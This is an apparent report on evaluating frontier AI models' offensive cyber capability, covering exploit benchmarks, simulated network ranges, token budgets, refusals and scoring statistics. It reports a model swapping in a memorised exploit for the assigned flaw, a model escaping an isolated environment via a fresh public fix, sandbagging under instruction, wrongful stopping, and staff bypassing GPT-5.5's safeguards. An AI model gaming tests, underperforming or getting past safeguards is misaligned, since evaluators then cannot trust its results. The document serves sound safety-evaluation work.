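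Irregular makes attempts comparable by giving every model the same target, goal, starting position, tools and information in each challenge. The model chooses how to attack. In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary app with no special permissions on a physical phone and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. A hidden flag, readable only if the attack works, proves success.

Testers who use known flaws can measure a challenge's difficulty by the share of people who solve it. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes 17 challenges that had each been solved by between 30% and 86% of human practitioners. Irregular can't do this for an attack that nobody has carried out, so it predicts the difficulty before testing models. It considers the programming language, how closely experts have examined the system, how often flaws have turned up in it, how many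 steps an attack would probably take and how strong the defences are. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the models' results. The prediction for any one challenge can be inaccurate, so Irregular advises judging a model by its results on the whole suite.

Irregular also records partial progress. On some phones it installs an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. The model earns separate credit for this even if it never reaches the goal. This partly addresses a weakness of open-ended tests, which is that when a model fails completely, nobody knows whether a successful attack was possible.

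Real systems change, and a flaw that was unknown in June may have a public write-up by September. Irregular therefore dates each version of the suite and compares models only if they were tested on the same version at the same time. Some challenges deliberately use old software with a known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, a total that may therefore combine discovery of new flaws with exploitation of known ones. According to OpenAI's system card, the successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target.

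OpenAI has a smaller test called Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges based on software similar to its internal systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days that OpenAI is still reporting to the maintainers. The flags make success easy to check, and a model is unlikely to have read about vulnerabilities that are not public. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

### Triage by the model

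None of the five main benchmarks (CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and FrontierCyber) scores triage separately. But a model given a crash in ExploitGym has to decide whether it is worth pursuing, and this decision affects the result. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. Some of these judgments were probably right, but a model that gives up wrongly gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill to continue. A model in ExploitBench can also end its work by declaring further progress infeasible, so *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses that benchmark to study how the rules for running an agent affect its score.

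The input supplied for one V8 flaw in ExploitGym crashed only a version of V8 meant for developers. On the normal version it produced a harmless error message, so a busy reviewer could easily have dismissed the flaw. GPT-5.4 found a variant that exposed memory on the normal version, and after several more steps it ran its own code. It could no longer do so with the usual protections back on. The flaw's severity therefore depended on how the software was set up.

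People also misjudge how useful a flaw will be to an attacker. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which a flaw proved much more useful to Mythos Preview than experienced researchers had expected. In one, the model used a route that Lee and another expert had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

### Triage by the tester

When models report new flaws, the tester has to triage the reports, which can greatly reduce the total. In CyberGym's main experiment, models were supposed to reproduce old flaws, but they also produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions of programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions, and 35 still caused a crash. They then examined the causes by hand and removed duplicates, which left nine previously unreported flaws.

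The step from 759 to 35 takes little effort because a computer can rerun the inputs. Deciding whether two crashes have the same cause is harder, because one mistake in the code can make a program fail in several places. When looking for incomplete repairs, the researchers used software to find similar error reports but inspected the close matches themselves.

Assessing severity takes more judgement. Irregular points out that the faulty code may not run in the version people use, or an attacker may have no way to send it the necessary input. OpenAI's experts had a related problem after asking Astra to attack a browser without their help. The model had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that its copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They gave Astra the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without their check,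 OpenAI would have been wrong about which protections the first exploit could defeat.

The tester also has to give the maintainers enough detail to confirm and repair the flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues reported 34 zero-days from their experiments, including 25 from a separate search of 431 projects. Maintainers had patched ten by the time the paper was published. The researchers planned to withhold the inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. Such embargoes are one reason public accounts of new flaws are often vague.

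Agents can do some of the checking. In an audit of 58 ExploitGym runs, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human experts every time on whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and a Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. In the other two, Claude gave credit for an unrelated flaw. For another benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, OpenAI added an agent to trace the cause of each crash because the public grading program was not accurate enough. These agents had a known flaw to compare with, but when a flaw is new, an expert still needs to establish what is wrong and whether it matters.

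A model can produce crashes continuously, but an expert has to spend time confirming each flaw, which limits how many findings can be counted. In the search of 431 projects, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate zero-days. If a laboratory has ten times as many crashes and the same number of experts, its published total may depend more on the experts' working hours than on the model. Totals from two laboratories are comparable only if both confirmed and deduplicated their findings in the same way.

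### GPT-6 Astra's scores

The table combines results from the system card and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The percentages for Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber are shares of challenges solved.

| Test | Material | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
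| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 files from privately developed programs | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all with zero-days | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real systems | 38.1% | 15.0% |

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the public product's safeguards, so these scores measure the model's ability rather than what an ordinary user can get from it. According to the announcement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench and 22.0% on ExploitGym. Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, about the same as Sol.

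ExploitGym scores from different sources may not be comparable. In the original paper, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%), but Machine Heart reports 25.95%. The paper allowed two hours per task, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of them. For Astra, OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks.

### What the recent flaws suggest about contamination

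OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was partly due to contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, made public in 2024, and used it to run its own code. Lee and Brumley's automatic checks evidently did not prevent this substitution, though the two had argued that these checks made a separate judge unnecessary.

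OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026; system card). Astra scored 39.0% on it. Because the two percentages probably measure different things, the drop from 100% may not be strong evidence that the model had relied on memory.

On the original set, OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit for each of the 16 steps. Running code in any one attempt earns full marks for that flaw. A model that only reached the repaired code would earn one step on every flaw and score 6.25%. Sol scored lower than that on the recent set, at 5.5%, although even weak models usually reach the repaired code when they have the patch. This suggests that the recent set is scored differently, and OpenAI describes the recent results as rates of code execution. Astra's 39.0% is therefore most likely the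 share of single attempts in which it ran its own code.

If so, the scoring could account for much of the gap. A model with a 39% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of flaws, if all the flaws were equally hard. In practice its successes would probably cluster on the easier flaws, so the combined figure would be lower, though it could still be well above 39%.

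The recent flaws may also be harder. Lee and Brumley found that most models did much better on some types of V8 flaw than on others, so a different mix would change the score even if no model had seen any of the flaws. V8's developers may also have strengthened its defences since the older flaws were found. With only 20 flaws, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

CyberGym offers a cleaner comparison because it graded old and new flaws in the same way. It divided the flaws by whether they became public before or after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference in success rates for the four models tested. However, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and with only 142 newer flaws the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. These were also 2025 models that solved few tasks, so the result is weak evidence about a model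 like Astra.

Contamination can't easily explain Astra's lead over Sol. The lead is large on the recent V8 flaws, SRE-Bench and Sandbox Bench, where the models had little or nothing to remember. On the original ExploitBench, Astra's score was already at the maximum, so the gap looked smaller than it was. The recent V8 set is more useful for comparing the two models, but only until OpenAI tests a model whose training data runs past August 2026.

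## Simulated networks for models that solve the single challenges

By May 2026 the strongest models were solving almost all the long tasks in AISI's narrow suite, including some that would take an expert more than a working day. Testers therefore also have models attack a whole simulated network, called a cyber range. Ranges are harder to solve completely than single challenges, but the hardest one AISI has used took five months to build, and two models solved it on the first attempt.

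### What saturation does to a test

AISI summarises a model's results on the narrow suite as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. To calculate a horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hardly failed even on the six longest tasks, so nobody can say with any confidence how long their horizons are.

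AISI keeps the suite usable by limiting each run to 2.5 million tokens. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit preserves the comparison with older models but understates what the new ones can do. It also favours models that use few tokens, even if other models could solve the same tasks with more.

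Saturation also makes it harder to measure how fast models are improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The bigger loss for a laboratory deciding on a release is that the suite's results can no longer reassure anyone. If every new frontier model passes, the laboratory learns only that its model is no worse at these tasks than the last one. The suite can still help with weaker models, which fail parts of it.

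### From one machine to a network

A capture-the-flag challenge usually has one target. In a range, the agent has to get from its starting machine to a distant one through several others. It maps the network, breaks into a machine, looks there for a password or another weakness, and uses what it finds to reach the next. Much of what it finds is useless, and it has to remember the rest for hours. According to Ghanem, one reason AISI moved beyond contest challenges in early 2025 was that they lacked this complexity.

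Long attacks are difficult partly because each added step is another chance to fail. An agent that must complete 32 steps in a row without retries will finish about 27% of its runs if it succeeds at each step 96% of the time, and about 52% if it succeeds 98% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry and some steps are much harder than others. But they show how two models with nearly equal scores on single challenges can get very different results on a range.

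Most early attempts at a range fail, so testers record how far each run got instead of only counting completed attacks. The attack in The Last Ones, AISI's first widely reported range, has 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how these form nine milestones. An agent that surveys the network and steals a login but never reaches the final database still gets credit for the milestones it passed.

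Partial credit shows progress before any model can finish, but it is a rough measure of danger. An attacker who completes 31 steps but can't open the database gets no data. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that goes from 10 steps to 12 may have improved more than one that goes from 2 to 8. Testers can number the steps only if someone has planned the route in advance.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

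The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in which the agent must copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out what a compiled program does. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. The models get up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit on the narrow suite. No model can fit that much text in its context window, so the scaffold condenses the earlier parts as the run continues.

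In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete attempts.

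GPT-5.5 later finished 3 of 10 attempts too. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview raised that model's result to 6 of 10. Chance could explain some of the rise, since each checkpoint made only ten attempts, but the newer one also finished a second range that no earlier model had finished.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial part.

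A model may also fail because its token budget is too small. In the April tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

Both ranges were easy targets in other ways. The agent started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

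### One model on three kinds of test

Comparing single challenges with long attacks is hard when different testers have tried different models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* avoids this problem by covering one model on three suites. Irregular ran the tests without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in the public product.

| Suite | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol's result |
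|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 22 single challenges of medium or hard difficulty | Solved all 22 at least once |
| CyScenarioBench | 11 attacks with many stages | Solved 7; 28% average success |
| FrontierCyber | 197 challenges on real systems, with no planted flaws | Solved 19 |

Sol averaged 98% on the Atomic suite's attacks on simulated networks and 91% on its tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but its average success on the long scenarios was only 28%. It never solved four of the eleven long scenarios. If Irregular weighted all eleven equally, Sol succeeded on about 44% of attempts at the other seven. Irregular found that the model's performance fell when it had to reason consistently over a long period or make quick decisions.

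The FrontierCyber score is low for a different reason, which is that when real products have their defences on, it is hard to find any way past them. A model that scores 19 out of 197 can still be dangerous. In one success, Sol found an unknown flaw in a widely used database server that let a user with read-only access run commands on the machine. Irregular estimates that this would take an experienced practitioner several days. In another, Sol found a flaw in fully updated phones that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.

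A third success relied on a published fix rather than an unknown flaw. The model had to escape from an isolated environment for running code. It noticed that the developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix was for, and attacked the installed version, which didn't have it yet. The model had the flag five hours after the developers added the fix, and users got the repaired version four days later. This is a realistic danger, but the fix gave the model a hint that Irregular hadn't planned to provide.

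The Atomic results also show why "solved at least once" is a weak measure for strong models, because it does not reflect how often they fail. Sol solved all 22 challenges in evasion (avoiding detection by security tools) at least once, but its average success rate in that domain was only 56%.

Small differences in the averages also deserve little weight. Irregular's earlier report gives Sol 98%, 91% and 56% in the three domains, while its later report on GPT-6 Astra gives Sol 94%, 85% and 51%. Since Sol's scores differ by four to six points between the two reports, the one-point gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 in vulnerability research (91% against 92%) is no evidence that either is better.

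### Zero Energy

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, to be harder than The Last Ones. It has much stronger security, and nobody planted a route through it. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

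The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows systems form three groups, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run automatic protection. The agent starts on a separate computer with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. It has to recover the scrambled password of the research group's main administrator, and AISI gives it no instructions on how to do this.

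| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

(An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs are for successful runs.)

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

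The pass rates clearly separate both Astra models from Sol but not from each other, so Zero Energy was saturated on first use as a test of whether the strongest models can finish. AISI has to compare the Astra models on time and cost, on which the newer one did more than twice as well. Zero Energy could still be informative about models from other developers, which AISI plans to test.

The technical report, as Help Net Security quotes it, also says that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that models don't need to do such research when a range has a planted route. But Sol also faced a range without a planted route and never got through it, which suggests that the Astra models are better at this kind of work.

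### How much the caveats matter

The most awkward caveat is that the models started with more access than AISI intended. AISI meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip this step by disguising their connections as internal ones. They could then reach protected services and the servers that manage logins. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

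Because of the mistake, the test is not evidence that either model could have broken in from the internet. The mistake affects the comparison with The Last Ones much less, since the models also began that test with access to the network. Companies misconfigure routers too, so a real intruder might find a similar opening. But 23 successes on a network with this mistake don't show how often the models would have succeeded without it.

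The absence of human defenders matters more for what would happen in a real attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, so an alert team would have had most of a day to notice it, and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. The later report from Irregular suggests that the models are weak at avoiding detection, which a security team would have tested. Average success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52% between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while success in the other two domains rose to 100%. Zero Energy shows that the models can get past strong technical defenses, but it provides little evidence of whether they can do so unnoticed.

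AISI also turned off a set of Windows features because they did not work well inside the simulation. These included Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets apart from the rest of the system. Intruders often use stolen logins to move between machines, so this may have made the attack easier, depending on the route each run took. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, but this helped the attacker less than it might seem, since many companies are at least two months behind with their updates.

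Other differences from a real company could make the simulated network easier or harder to attack. The network was small and ran entirely on the simulated company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users for an attacker to deceive, and no neglected old systems, which are often the easiest way in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

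AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This seriously limits any claim about what an ordinary customer could do with the public product, but it doesn't weaken the result as a measure of ability.

Some caveats suggest that the result may understate the models' ability. AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could each improve performance, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' ability to attack this network, but less so for attacks on a defended company, where a security team, which the test lacked, could pull the success rate well below 100%.

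AISI plans to test separately whether a model can get into the network and whether it can succeed once inside, two questions that the router mistake mixed. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds from the inside but fails from the outside, AISI will know that getting in is still an obstacle.

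## Running the tests and reading the scores

Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 0% on Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues because it refused every challenge. A score depends on both the model's hacking ability and how the tester runs the test. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. They have to choose the version of the model, its tools, how many tokens it may use and how many attempts it gets. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

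### Which version takes the test

A tester first has to choose which checkpoint of a model to test. AISI has tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on simulated networks. The name "Mythos Preview" refers to the older checkpoint in AISI's first post on the model and to the newer one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

Safeguards can affect scores much more. Kassianik and colleagues gave most models three runs at each of 39 Cybench challenges, or 117 runs per model. They ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the developers' own commercial services and the other models through outside providers, and counted refusals as failures.

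| Model | Published score | Runs solved | Runs refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0 | 117 | 0 |

(The numbers of runs solved follow from the published scores, to the nearest run.)

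Sol scored far lower on Cybench than the smaller models in its family, Luna and Terra, mostly because of its safeguards. Sol succeeded in all 11 runs in which it didn't refuse, and all but one of Terra's failures were refusals. Sol also solved all 22 single challenges at least once when Irregular tested it without safeguards.

Leaving out the refused runs would not fix the problem, because the challenges a model refuses may be harder than the ones it accepts. The count of refusals is also approximate, since it relies on a search for apologetic phrases and on notices from the providers' filters. To measure ability, a tester needs a version of the model without safeguards. A test with the safeguards on measures what a customer gets, unless the customer finds a way around them. AISI's staff took six hours to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude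 Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Refusals can also go unnoticed, because the pass rate counts them as ordinary failures. AISI reviewed the full transcripts of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 challenges and found that one model had refused in about 30% of its 710 attempts. It usually typed its apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. Other models worked for a while and then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help.

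A model might also fail on purpose. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence at the time that they did so unprompted.

### Tools and instructions

AISI used a simple scaffold for the attempts it reviewed. The model had a command line, Python, two tools for taking compiled programs apart, and one for submitting flags. If it wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue. Three of the older models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI thought different instructions might have raised this share. Two other models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

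Faults like these can lower a score without producing an error message, so testers have to look for them in the transcripts. Fixing them can be worth the effort, since AISI raised a model's score by nearly ten percentage points with two weeks of work on the scaffold described earlier.

The tester also decides how much to tell the model. *RangeFactory* (2026), which introduces a way to generate simulated networks, compares four models at three levels of information. All four did much better when the prompt named the services to attack and their known vulnerabilities. A smaller amount of help made only a modest difference. Each model had one run per network at each level, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns (messages from the model). Refusing, stopping early and running out of budget all counted as failures, so the score alone doesn't show why a model failed.

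### How many tokens to allow

Testers used to set low token limits because older models soon got stuck and gained little from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, and models released in November 2025 gained more than their predecessors. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

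In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with five runs per challenge. It counts a model's score as still rising if the gain from the last doubling of the token budget is equivalent to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal their full ability.

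A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. As a rough rule, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The rule has large exceptions. For example, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. But the rule explains why a model may seem unable to do long tasks when it has only run out of tokens.

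AISI found that newer, more capable models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A higher average score can therefore hide worse results on some tasks.

Large token budgets are affordable for single challenges. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a laboratory to keep the limit at 2.5 million tokens. A better reason is to keep results comparable with older ones.

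Irregular suggests choosing the token limit based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that hardly any run succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Successes are cheapest at the lowest point, but a tester who wants to find the most a model can do may need to spend more.

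Testers can work out how a run would have ended under a lower spending limit without repeating it. They record how much the model had spent when it found the flag and count the run as a failure if that amount exceeds the lower limit. Kassianik and colleagues did this for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench. The model scored 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per run, and the same runs gave a score of 76.1% with a limit of $0.80. GPT-5.5 solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80, so the higher limit helped it less.

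The same number of tokens can also be used for one long run or several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a command line. On average, models solved 65.7% of tasks in one run of 10 million tokens, and 72.0% at least once in ten runs of 1 million tokens. Newer models benefited less from splitting the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the single long run. These were not hacking tasks, but they required similar work with tools.

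Readers often can't tell which settings a tester used. The same paper surveys 61 published sources on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Of these sources, 42 did not report a token limit and 34 did not report the number of runs per task.

### Three ways to count successes

The mean pass rate is the share of all runs that succeed, usually averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Partial credit gives the model points for the steps it completes, even if it never reaches the flag.

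These measures can differ widely for the same runs. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Its mean pass rate was therefore 30% and its partial credit about 69%. Because it finished at least once, its pass@10 on this one task was 100%.

If a model has the same chance p of solving a task in every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance per run has about a 65% chance over ten runs (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

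This formula does not work for a whole suite if some tasks are much harder than others. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved 68.7%, so many of its failures were on tasks where retrying rarely helped. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

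The more useful measure depends on the attack. If the attacker can easily retry without being noticed, one success in ten attempts may be enough. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the mean pass rate is a better guide.

Testers also need to decide how many flags an agent may submit in one run. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three, while AISI set no limit in the attempts it reviewed. Extra guesses barely help when the flag is random, but the model does learn from a rejection that it has to keep working. A real intruder often gets similar feedback, since it is usually clear whether a stolen password works.

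### What ten runs can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 30%. A 95% Wilson interval can express this uncertainty. It contains every possible success rate p that differs from the observed share by no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of runs. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%. For 30 successes in 100 runs, it narrows to about 22% to 40%.

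The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and the older one finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint's interval, about 31% to 83%, overlaps widely with the older one's. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

Small changes in the count also look large as percentages. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later gave the model's result as 3 of 10. That difference of one run raises the success rate from 20% to 30%.

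A result of 0 out of 10 is easy to overinterpret. A model with a 26% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so by the usual one-sided 95% standard, ten failures exclude only success rates above about 26%. To exclude rates above 5%, a tester would need 59 straight failures. Even a 5% chance could be dangerous, because an attacker who can try 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

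These calculations assume that the runs are independent and the settings stay the same. If a server is broken in all ten runs, the failures provide no evidence about the model's ability, even if the interval is narrow.

### AISI's cyber time horizon, step by step

To calculate a model's time horizon, AISI starts with the expert times for the tasks in its narrow suite. It then runs the model on the tasks and counts only successes within the token limit, normally 2.5 million.

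Next, AISI fits a curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It uses a form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no result. One common version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the results. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

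Suppose a model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks and halve whenever the task length doubles. Its success rate is then 94% on 15-minute tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. Horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate, and a horizon does not mean that the model always solves tasks up to that length.

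To estimate the speed of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied growth in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out individual models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from results published by METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering. This similar result gives some support for a fast trend, though hacking and software engineering share many skills.

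Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely failed, even on the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more, so AISI could not estimate their 80% horizons with any confidence. AISI can check how stable a horizon is by randomly resampling the tasks and runs in its results 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For these two models, the upper end of the resulting range was very high, because curves with very different horizons fit the same near-perfect results.

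The token limit also affects the horizon and the trend. According to AISI, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon of frontier models from about two hours to 14. For models from the past year, it makes the trend about 60% steeper. If the same increase applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the fitted curve past AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours. The increase from two hours to 14 is still good evidence that models can do much more than they show under the standard limit, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a model would handle a two-day task.

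### Comparing scores on the expert tier

AISI's scores for its expert-level tasks can be hard to compare across posts. In an April 2026 post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. At the end of that month, it published results for GPT-5.5, which The Decoder and Digital Watch reported. In those results, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Using Mythos Preview's score from the earlier post would reverse their ranking.

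A new checkpoint probably doesn't explain the lower score. When AISI introduced a checkpoint in May, it said this was newer than the one in its previous reports, so both scores should come from the older checkpoint.

The score may have dropped because the tasks or settings changed. AISI says the 73% score is an average over five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens each. The Decoder and Digital Watch don't give the number of runs or the token limit for the later comparison, and they don't explain the drop. AISI has also used several versions of its suite. The transcript review covered 71 tasks, GPT-5.5's results come from a suite of 95, and the comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

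If AISI again used five runs per task, the expert tier would need at least 21 tasks, or 105 runs, to produce all four percentages in the later comparison. The April score is also possible with 21 tasks.

| Model | Expert-tier score | Successful runs, if there were 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first post | 73% | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview, later comparison | 68.6% | 72 |
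| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
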